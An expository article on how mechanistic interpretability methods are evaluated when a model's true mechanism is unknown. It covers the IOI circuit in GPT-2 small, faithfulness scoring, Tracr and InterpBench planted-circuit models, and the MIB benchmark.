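# Evaluating interpretability methods on trained models whose true mechanism is unknown

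## The problem of scoring an explanation when the mechanism is unknown

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations depend on numbers called weights, which an automatic process called training adjusts until the network does well on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using, so interpretability research tries to work it out afterwards. The branch called mechanistic interpretability tries to find the mechanism, which is the internal computation that produces the output from the input.

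Researchers have proposed many interpretability methods, but it is hard to tell which of them work. Most networks of interest are naturally trained models, meaning that they learned only from data for their task and that nobody chose their internal computation in advance. There is therefore no known mechanism to check an explanation against. The only complete record of how the language model GPT-2 small picks its next word is its 117 million weights, which are what needs explaining. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

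The methods return different kinds of object. Some rank the parts of an input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image, by how much they influenced the output. Some give a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. Others give features, where a feature is a direction (or some other part) of the network's internal signals that supposedly stands for one concept, such as the color blue. Others give a rule in words. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also distinguishes work that starts from the components and asks what each one does from work that starts from a concept and looks for components that match it. The second kind can mislead, because a search for the best match to a concept will usually find one whether or not the network uses the concept.

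### One sentence about an apple

Much of the field's testing has used a single small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

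GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a list of numbers that the network's layers update in turn. Two types of component make these updates. Attention heads, 12 in each of the 12 layers, carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at a single position. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input, and a connection, or edge, is the route from one component's output to another's input. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

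In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assign these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others turn attention away from that name, and a group they call name movers copies the remaining name to the output. One feature in this explanation is the position of the repeated name, which the earlier heads pass to the later ones.

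Correct answers alone could not have established any of this. "Output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on every sentence of the IOI form, so a network could follow either rule and always be correct. Trained models with similar accuracy can also differ internally. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model, Pythia-160m, that differ only in the random seed. All ten reach 91 to 99% accuracy on IOI. They then measured how many attention heads must have their outputs replaced with those from a second sentence for the model to prefer that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs need one head, four need two, three need three, and in the last run the smallest set they found has five. They also built two tiny networks, one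 with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a given delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

So evaluators have to look inside the model, where signals can be ambiguous in the same way as outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to every doctor in those data might represent "doctor" or "male", and only an input from outside the training distribution can show which.

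### Ablation and the faithfulness ratio

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Most scoring relies on intervention. The basic intervention is ablation, which means replacing an internal signal with something uninformative and observing the output. Common replacements are zeros (zero ablation), the signal's average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), and the signal's value on another input (resampling).

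Take one of the name movers in the apple sentence. Zeros wipe out everything the head contributes, including the information that a name of some sort should come next. The average over many sentences with unrelated names keeps that general information and removes the part about which name. Resampling from a sentence about other people supplies the wrong name's information in place of the right one's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice therefore settles what task the circuit has to perform. Anyone who wants the circuit to include the machinery for deciding that a name comes next should use zeros; anyone who takes that as given should use means. (Wang and colleagues used means, partly because zeros gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a signal's usual average.)

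Resampling is called an interchange intervention when it is used to test whether a network behaves like a hypothesized algorithm. The experimenter sets chosen internal signals to the values they take on a second input and observes the output. Suppose someone claims that certain activations in GPT-2 small hold the identity of the repeated name. They run the apple sentence but give those activations the values they have when Mary, rather than John, hands over the apple. The three-step algorithm now discards "Mary" and outputs "John", and the network agrees with it if it also outputs "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the two outputs agree.

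For circuits the usual score is faithfulness: how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods applied to pretrained language models, write it as a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the alternative, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", the alternative is "John", and the full network gives *m*(*N*) = 4. Replacing every component's activation with its value on a sentence whose answer is "John" gives *m*(∅) = −2. Ablating only the components outside the circuit gives *m*(*C*) = 3.4. The circuit has then recovered 3.4 − (−2) = 5.4 of a possible 4 − (−2) = 6, a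 faithfulness of 0.9. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full network.

It's easy to read too much into this number, because it depends on how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues left out the baseline and compared *m*(*C*) with *m*(*N*) directly. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of its performance. On the invented numbers, their formula gives 0.85, while the ratio above gives 0.9. Miller and colleagues re-scored the same IOI circuit under several reasonable variations, such as cutting connections instead of whole components, or dividing before averaging instead of after. The scores varied widely, sometimes rising above 100% or falling below zero, and a few individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

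A faithfulness above 1 is not necessarily a mistake. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that it can happen when the parts outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, so that ablating them strengthens it. On IOI, GPT-2 small has heads that suppress the answer by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

A bigger problem is redundancy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it is only half of the mechanism. They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where ablating all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a second measure, completeness, which is measured by ablating the circuit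 and leaving everything else running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, but either circuit in the two-circuit network would score 1 on both.

### Four things that "ground truth" can mean

If interventions can mislead like this, it is natural to test interpretability methods on cases where the answer is known. But papers use "ground truth" to describe quite different amounts of knowledge.

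At one extreme, the experimenter has specified the whole circuit. This is possible with a compiled model, a network whose weights a program writes so that it carries out a chosen algorithm. It is also possible with some planted models, which the experimenter trains or fine-tunes to carry out a chosen computation or rule. If the training ties particular steps to particular components, as in the InterpBench collection, every connection in the circuit is known. A method can then be scored by checking its output against the known circuit. The usual summary is AUROC, the chance that the method scores a connection in the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is guessing. To report AUROC for IOI, Mueller and colleagues had to train a network with a known IOI circuit.

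Sometimes the experimenter plants only the input-output rule. In *Pando* (2026), models learn to make decisions according to a known decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no tests. The tree determines what the model should output but not which heads or neurons compute it, and as the ten Pythia runs show, there may be many ways to arrange that computation. The experimenter can therefore check whether an explanation names the right rule, but not whether it is right about where in the model the rule is computed.

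The known part may instead be the data. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, are often tested this way. An experimenter can create artificial activations by adding together chosen features, then check whether the SAE recovers those features. A related test uses synthetic inputs with a known labeling rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determined the labels from those that influence the model's predictions, because the two may differ. If the model has learned a shortcut, a method that faithfully reports it would score worse against the labeling rule and better against the features the model uses.

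The last case is the ordinary one, a naturally trained model whose mechanism nobody knows for certain. Researchers test methods on these models by checking whether the methods recover a published circuit, most often the IOI circuit, which treats an earlier explanation as the correct answer. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call the published circuits "reference circuits", keep them separate from models with known mechanisms, and do not assume that the reference is always better than rival circuits. Wang and colleagues' checks of their own IOI circuit justify this caution. They searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, and found removals after which their circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, when the full model's original logit difference was 3.56.

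### Scoring without an answer key

Four sorts of evidence remain available in the ordinary case.

Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are measures of causal fidelity. If an explanation names the right parts of a model, intervening on those parts, or on all the others, should have the effects the explanation implies. A good result is strong evidence only if it covers the model's mistakes. A circuit that answers correctly where the full model errs has failed to reproduce the model, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit against the model's own choice of answer. The result also has to come from the circuit rather than from the intervention. Geng and colleagues point out that the retained components compute with altered inputs, under conditions that may never arise in the intact network, and that a circuit might score well because it happens to be compatible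 with the replacements.

An explanation shows agreement if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the method's random seed, its settings, or the wording of the prompts. Barez and colleagues call this stability. The network must stay fixed during the test, because two training runs may produce different mechanisms, in which case the explanations should differ. Agreement also has to come from the network and not from the method. A method that always attributed behavior to the last layer would give consistent explanations regardless of the network's mechanism. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. An explanation is identifiable if the criteria in use admit only one, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that common interpretability questions often lack this property, because several pathways in a network may each be enough to produce the behavior.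 Two methods could then return different circuits that both pass every test.

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a negative control, a case with nothing to find, on which a sound method should score badly. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis reported regions that responded to the emotions. Networks with random weights can serve as the negative control in interpretability, and *Dead Salmons* collects reports of attribution maps, SAEs and causal methods that return plausible explanations for them. A method needs to show a clear gap between the real case and the control, and how much the gap means depends on the control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores better than all of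 its random sets. This rules out pure noise but can't rank the 75 circuits. Random components are also a weak control. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiments, ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the target word at about 99.8% of its original value.

The remaining test is prediction of held-out behavior, the model's outputs on inputs that played no part in forming the explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that an algorithm that is supposed to be general should also produce the right behavior on a new version of the task. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating *both* names should cause more errors, so they added a sentence about Mary before John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence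 mentioned John instead, as a control, the rate was 0.4%.

That is decent evidence that the repetition matters. It is weaker evidence for the circuit, since the model still favored the right name three times out of four without the supposed cue, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. *Pando* therefore uses a stricter standard, counting only the improvement in prediction over methods that never look inside the model. The choice of test inputs matters just as much. The "occurs once" rule and the "not the subject" rule predict equally well on ordinary IOI sentences, so telling which is better requires sentences where they disagree.

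## Tracr and InterpBench: networks built to contain a known circuit

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to choose every weight yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for this purpose, which translates readable code into the weights of a transformer. The code is written in RASP, a small language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Some RASP operations roughly correspond to multilayer perceptrons, and others to attention heads.

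### Compiling a three-line program

Lindner and colleagues' main example is `frac_prevs`, a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The first line, `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line, `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`, selects for each position that position and all earlier ones. The third line, `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`, averages the marks over the selected positions. At the third position, the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3.

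Tracr turns this program into weights in six steps. First, it draws the program as a graph showing which results feed into which. Second, it lists every value each result could take. The vocabulary and input length are finite, so this list is too. Third, it translates each operation separately into a piece of network. The first line becomes a multilayer perceptron that acts as a lookup table from tokens to 0 or 1, and the other two lines together become one attention head. Fourth, it arranges these pieces in layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. Fifth, it reserves separate slots for each variable in the residual stream, the list of numbers passed through the network for each token. Sixth, it writes out the weight matrices.

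The finished model has 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. On "x a c x", the first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first multilayer perceptron writes a 1 into the `is_x` slot at both x's. The next attention layer attends equally to the current and earlier positions. At "c" it gives a third of its attention to each of "x", "a" and "c", so it writes the weighted sum of their `is_x` values, 1/3, into the `frac_prevs` slot. A final multilayer perceptron does nothing.

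Everything in this network has a known purpose, but trained networks look very different. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero. Tracr also reserves slots for each variable in every layer, even layers that don't use it. Trained networks seem to use their dimensions much more efficiently. They can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Tracr models have no superposition. RASP also can't express a component that only makes one next word somewhat more likely, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. A method could therefore do well on Tracr models just by reading the slots one at a time, and still be useless on GPT-2.

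Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the original weights and trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer numbers, penalizing any difference from the original model in the output or at any layer. The `frac_prevs` model still worked with 6 numbers per token instead of 14. It had lost the dimensions for irrelevant tokens, and some of the others overlapped, much as theories of superposition predict.

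Compression worked less well on a sorting program. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The original model records where each token should go using one slot per possible position, while the compressed model seems to use a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the compressed model, even though training had adjusted only one matrix and had explicitly penalized differences from the original.

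### Training a circuit into a network

Gupta and colleagues start at the other end. They take a new transformer and train all of its weights by gradient descent, the usual method, but add penalties that push its components to behave like the components of a Tracr model. The starting point is interchange intervention training, which Geiger and others introduced in 2022. The experimenter first decides which component of the network should carry out which step of the algorithm. Training then repeatedly picks two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*, and a step *V* of the algorithm. It runs the algorithm on *b* with *V* set to the value it takes on *s*, does the same to the matching components Π(*V*) of the network, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs:

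$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

Here *H* is the algorithm, *L* is the network, and IntInv is the output after the interchange intervention. Suppose *b* is "x a c x", *s* is "a a x x", and *V* is the `is_x` step. The marks from *s* are 0, 0, 1, 1, and with them the algorithm outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The network has to output the same when the component assigned to `is_x` takes its activations from *s*.

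This loss does not constrain the components that have no assigned step, so they may still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three parts, only one of which the experimenter has matched to the algorithm. The matched part might compute 3*x* + 2 while the other two add *x* and −*x* to the output. Because the other two cancel, the network is always right and passes every intervention on the matched part. But each of them does affect the output, so a circuit finder that correctly reported them would be marked wrong because the circuit used as ground truth leaves them out.

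Strict interchange intervention training, Gupta and colleagues' addition, also intervenes on the unmatched components. If *U* is one of these and *y*<sub>b</sub> is the right answer for the base input, the strictness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, U)\big)$$

so the network pays a penalty whenever swapping *U* moves it away from the right answer. In the example, taking the "*x*" part from the source changes the output from 3*b* + 2 to 2*b* + *s* + 2, which is wrong unless *s* equals *b*. A third loss rewards ordinary correct answers with no intervention. For the main models, training continues until two scores reach 100% on validation inputs. One is interchange intervention accuracy. The other is a strict version of it, the share of interventions on unmatched components that leave the output unchanged. Without the strictness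 loss, many components outside the intended circuit had sizable effects on the output.

InterpBench contains 86 models trained in this way. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an earlier collection called TracrBench. The last model carries out a simplified, three-step version of the IOI circuit. The IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained for MIB closely follows the same recipe. Gupta and colleagues' main evaluation uses 16 of the Tracr-based models, and they added the other 69 afterwards. The tasks are small, such as `frac_prevs`, removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keyword, checking whether a word has an odd number of letters, or copying the input.

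Some of the tasks may be too small. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) judged that a few of the public tasks do not work as intended and that others are "pure memorization". They considered five of the 16 the most robust, including `frac_prevs`. A network could memorize whether each word has an odd number of letters, for example, because the task only requires a lookup table from words to answers.

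### Two tests of realism

The first realism test compares weights. For `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues made histograms of the weights of a Tracr model, an InterpBench model and a naturally trained model, and measured how far apart the histograms were by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from the natural model was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. This answers the complaint about zeros, but a histogram contains very little information about a mechanism. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy what it computes without changing its histogram.

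In a second, more relevant test, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an automatic circuit finder, on all three kinds of model. They varied the threshold that determines how much ACDC discards, mean-ablated everything it discarded at each setting, and recorded how accurate the model still was. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the natural models' accuracies was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for Tracr models.

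Models trained without the strictness loss did slightly better than either, at 0.86, and their weights were also slightly closer to natural ones. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a substantial claim, but they are in the direction one would expect if stricter planting makes models less realistic. The "natural" models are also tiny transformers trained on the same toy tasks, so a good result means that the planted `frac_prevs` model resembles a network that learned `frac_prevs` by itself. It doesn't show that the planted model resembles a language model.

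### Ranking five circuit finders

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on networks with known circuits. ACDC works backward from the output, intervening on each connection and removing it if the effect is below a threshold. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components off, with a penalty for leaving many of them on. A second version masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once, using gradients (the rates at which the output changes as internal signals change) instead of a separate intervention for each connection. EAP with integrated gradients uses gradients from several points (ten in this study) instead of one, which gives a smoother estimate.

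Each method has an AUROC for each of the 16 models. The table compares ACDC with each of the other four methods. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen AUROC from the other method, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no advantage.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
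| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beats the original subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand showed little difference between them. ACDC's advantage over the connection version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but slight. Plain EAP does badly. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the last row that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant difference on 16 models is not enough to establish that.

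Some of the gap between ACDC and the original subnetwork probing may come from the scoring. Subnetwork probing chooses components, so Gupta and colleagues scored it on connections by counting a connection as chosen if the components at both ends were chosen. Under this rule, a method that finds exactly the right components can still be penalized for connections between them that the circuit does not use.

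The ranking also depends on the measure. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran both versions of EAP on the same 16 models and the IOI model. They counted how many connections they would have to add or delete to turn the reported circuit into the planted one. EAP with integrated gradients averaged 2.98 errors and plain EAP averaged 3.61, a much smaller gap than one would expect from the AUROCs. For both methods, about three quarters of the errors were missed connections.

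Yin and colleagues' own method did about as well, averaging 3.16 errors, without intervening on the network. It records activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to find which earlier components best predict each later one. This would probably give wrong results on most networks, because two components can vary together without either influencing the other. It may work here because the models were trained with the strictness loss, which pushes components outside the circuit toward constant activations, and a component that never varies can't correlate with anything.

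### What "the true circuit" means here

The evidence for a Tracr model's true circuit is its weights, which anyone can read. For an InterpBench model, the evidence is a set of tests that the model passed, so the known answer is only as reliable as those tests.

The models were trained to pass tests that use interchange interventions, and ACDC also finds circuits by intervening, so the training in effect favors ACDC. It may also have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. When Gupta and colleagues inspected the models by hand, they found unusually small gradients, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies reached 100%. A network that already gets everything right gains little from further changes, and its output may barely respond to small ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients could explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing did poorly. If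 so, part of the ranking reflects how the models learned their circuits and would not carry over to models trained in the ordinary way.

Gupta and colleagues tested each component with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. With the first two, no component outside a planted circuit changed the output more than 9% of the time in any of the 16 models, and most never changed it. But with zero ablation, half of the components outside the circuit changed the output at least 75% of the time in a model that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Gupta and colleagues write that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

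A fairly innocent explanation is that the strictness loss allows a component to add the same amount to the output on every input. Resampling or mean-ablating such a component changes nothing, but zero-ablating it removes a contribution that the rest of the network relies on. Whether the component belongs in the circuit depends partly on how "circuit" is defined, since it doesn't help distinguish one input from another but the network gives wrong answers without it.

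That explanation doesn't account for what happened when Gupta and colleagues ablated all the outside components at once. If each component were constant, replacing them all with their averages should not affect accuracy. For `frac_prevs`, accuracy fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original. It was 84% when they could be off by 0.25, which is a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. On the 14 tasks with discrete answers, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%, and copying the input was among the worst. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drops to activations that the network never normally encounters, and expect realistic models to have the same problem. But replacing a constant with its average doesn't create unusual activations. The drops suggest that the outside components do vary with the input, in ways that have little effect individually but add up when all are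 ablated. A faithfulness test on these models would therefore penalize the circuit known to be correct.

The strictness loss for the 16 main models swaps only one unmatched component at a time, and Anders speculates that two such components could therefore learn to compensate for each other. The 69 later models use the remedy from that post, which is to pick each unmatched component with probability one half during training and swap all the chosen ones together.

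The answer key is also coarse, because it specifies only which attention heads belong to the circuit. The training does not constrain whether a head contributes through where it attends, what it copies, or both, so Gupta and colleagues count a whole head as found if a method reports any part of it.

The "true circuit" of an InterpBench model is the set of heads and multilayer perceptrons that pass one particular test on inputs from the task. Swapping a component's activations for those it has on another input changes the output as the algorithm predicts if the component is in the circuit, and leaves the output the same if it isn't. This is a narrower claim than "true circuit" suggests, but a much firmer one than anybody can make about GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues ran the same check on the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and found that swapping one of its heads changes the answer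 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for heads and multilayer perceptrons outside it. Some components outside the circuit matter more than some inside it. Swapping the first multilayer perceptron changes the answer 99.9% of the time, but it isn't part of the published circuit because Wang and colleagues did not study it.

### Does a failure here carry over to large models?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and have a single function each, so that results on them may not represent larger models. They nevertheless see the benchmark as a worst-case analysis: a method that cannot recover accurate circuits here will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. (It is the easiest case for the method, and so the most damaging one to fail.)

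A method that fails on planted models has failed with nearly every known difficulty of finding circuits removed. These models have a few layers with up to four heads each and run one computation, whereas a large language model has far more components to search and runs many computations through the same ones. In GPT-2 small, each head in the IOI circuit has only a slight effect, probably because the work is spread out or duplicated. In the planted IOI model, swapping the median circuit component changes the answer 99% of the time, while swapping any component outside the circuit changes it at most 0.1% of the time. Part of this contrast arises because each planted step occupies an entire layer. The argument from failure makes no claim about methods that succeed. Lindner and colleagues say that passing on compiled models should count as "a minimum bar", and the same can hold for planted ones.

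The weak point is the assumption that planting a circuit only removes difficulties. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on properties that real models have and artificial ones lack. Usable gradients seem to be one such property. Plain EAP may fail because the planted models' gradients are tiny, and the gradients may be tiny because training continued until the models reached 100% on two unusual accuracy scores. If so, we can infer little from the failure about a language model that was not trained this way.

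The evidence on EAP doesn't settle which it is. Averaging gradients over several points fixed most of the problem, so the basic approach is sound and the problem comes from relying on the gradient at one point. Gupta and colleagues mention that other researchers had already raised problems with plain EAP, so the planted models may exaggerate a real weakness. One could test this by stopping training earlier, while the gradients are still of ordinary size, and checking whether plain EAP recovers.

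So the worst-case argument holds only for failures whose cause also exists in natural models. Missing a connection because two components do similar jobs would be worrying, since natural models have more of that overlap, but missing it because the gradient has vanished might not be. Because a low score can't distinguish these causes, someone has to diagnose an InterpBench failure before it counts as evidence against a method.

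### Richer planted models

Several projects have tried to make models with planted circuits more realistic. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained networks in which several circuits run through the same multilayer perceptron, hoping that single neurons would serve unrelated functions, as they do in language models. A token at the start of the input indicates which task to perform. They intended these networks for testing SAEs, because InterpBench's single-task models contain too few features to test SAEs well. The work stopped before they trained any SAEs or checked whether the neurons served several functions.

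In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) distilled three algorithms, written as RASP programs, into a pretrained language model that already had other abilities. They could then read the programs' variables from part of the model's residual stream. The model also did better than their baseline on inputs unlike its training data, which they take as a sign that it had learned the algorithm and not just memorized answers.

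*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 InterpBench circuits to test whether a language model agent, given a circuit, can work out what each component does. It labels the role of each of the 163 components in these circuits, which the original Tracr programs make possible. An agent may have read about the IOI circuit during training, so obscure toy tasks have an advantage here.

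Another approach is to reverse-engineer a trained network instead of planting a circuit in one. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network trained on a toy task and then reverse-engineered. The researchers plan to use it as a known answer for testing other methods. No one forced this network to use a particular mechanism, so realism is less of a concern, but the reverse-engineering could be wrong or incomplete. The network resembles a construction from earlier theoretical work, but the match is "suggestive rather than exact".

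Anders raises what may be the most awkward problem for all of this work. If SAEs trained on a planted model fail to produce the expected features, the SAEs may be bad, or the planting may not have worked. Telling these apart requires an independent way of looking inside the model, which is what the benchmark was supposed to provide.

Researchers therefore disagree about how much to rely on tests that use known-answer models. Supporters argue that these models replace many doubts with one, whether the model is realistic enough, and that building them better can reduce that doubt. They can cite a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to the 6502 microprocessor. The analyses gave plausible accounts that missed how the chip works, and researchers could tell only because engineers already understood the chip.

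The reply is that there is a trade-off between realism and certainty about the mechanism. A model trained in a realistic way may not learn the expected algorithm, as with the compressed sorting program, and a model forced to learn it may be strange because of the forcing, as the tiny gradients show. On this view, planted models are well worth testing on, but nobody should tune a method to raise its InterpBench score the way developers tune language models to raise exam scores. Barez and colleagues still list synthetic tasks with known circuits as a possible part of a shared benchmark, though the field has not yet agreed on such a benchmark.

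## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: scoring circuits in pretrained language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is an attempt at a shared benchmark that mostly does without known answers. Mueller and colleagues run circuit finders on four pretrained language models and score each method by the faithfulness of its circuits. They also run the methods on their planted IOI model. Comparing the two sets of scores gives a small but direct test of whether methods that find known circuits also do well on ordinary models. (MIB has a second track, for methods that match the variables of a hypothesized algorithm to a model's activations.)

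### Tasks, models and paired prompts

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues chose two of the four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, because researchers had already studied them heavily, and the other two because hardly anyone had studied them. One of these is a set of multiple-choice questions about colors in which the question gives away the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to handle the format. The other is ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions with an easy set and a challenge set. Some model-task pairs are excluded. For example, GPT-2 can't do multiple choice, and Gemma and Qwen split numbers into separate digits, which rules them out for arithmetic. Eleven pairs remain, counting the two ARC sets separately.

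Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual input, a second prompt that supplies the replacement activations for resampling. For the apple sentence, Mary hands over the apple instead, so the right answer becomes "John". For arithmetic, the counterfactual is a sum with different numbers, and for multiple choice, it is a question with different answer labels or a different order of answers. Fixing these pairs matters because, as Miller and colleagues argued, the replacement helps to define the task. If the counterfactual contained a random third name, the circuit would only have to score "Mary" above that name. Two teams that picked their own counterfactuals could therefore score different tasks under the same name.

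Developers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set, and can check progress on a public test set. For the official scores, they upload their circuits, or a score for every connection, and the benchmark's server evaluates them on a private test set. The private IOI sentences use names, places and objects that appear in none of the public ones. This protects well against overfitting, though some of the sets are small. The private test set has 1,000 IOI sentences but only 50 color questions.

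### How the methods score connections

Each method scores every connection. To get a circuit of a given size, one usually keeps the connections with the highest scores.

Exact edge patching is the most literal method. It runs the model on the apple sentence, replaces what one component sends to another with what it would have sent on the counterfactual, and records how far the logit difference *m* falls. Repeating this for every connection takes at least one run of the model per connection, so Mueller and colleagues could use the method only on the two smallest pretrained models.

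Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these falls at once. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where *a*<sub>u</sub> is the output of *u* on the original prompt, *a*′<sub>u</sub> is its output on the counterfactual, and the last factor is the rate at which *m* changes with the input to *v*. Suppose for simplicity that each activation is a single number, that *u* outputs 2 on the original and −1 on the counterfactual, and that *m* rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the input of *v*. Patching the connection would lower that input by 3, so EAP predicts that *m* will fall by 1.5. The prediction is only right if *m* keeps changing at the same rate all the way down, and in a network it often doesn't.

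EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the rate over several points between the two prompts, five in MIB. Mueller and colleagues test two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the numerical representations of the two prompts' words, and the network then computes everything after that as usual. EAP-IG-activations does the blending inside the network, one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation required by the number of layers.

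Information flow routes scores a connection by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's total input, on the assumption that a similar vector probably supplied much of that input. It then scales the scores so that all connections into a component sum to 1. The method uses no gradients or interventions, and its scores don't depend on the right answer or the counterfactual.

In mask learning, each connection has an adjustable probability of belonging to the circuit. The version in MIB, uniform gradient sampling, repeatedly ablates random selections of connections, some fully and some partly, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. The training objective favors low probabilities and an output close to the full model's. The final probabilities are the scores. Because many connections are ablated at once, this method accounts for how they act in combination, which exact patching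 and EAP do not.

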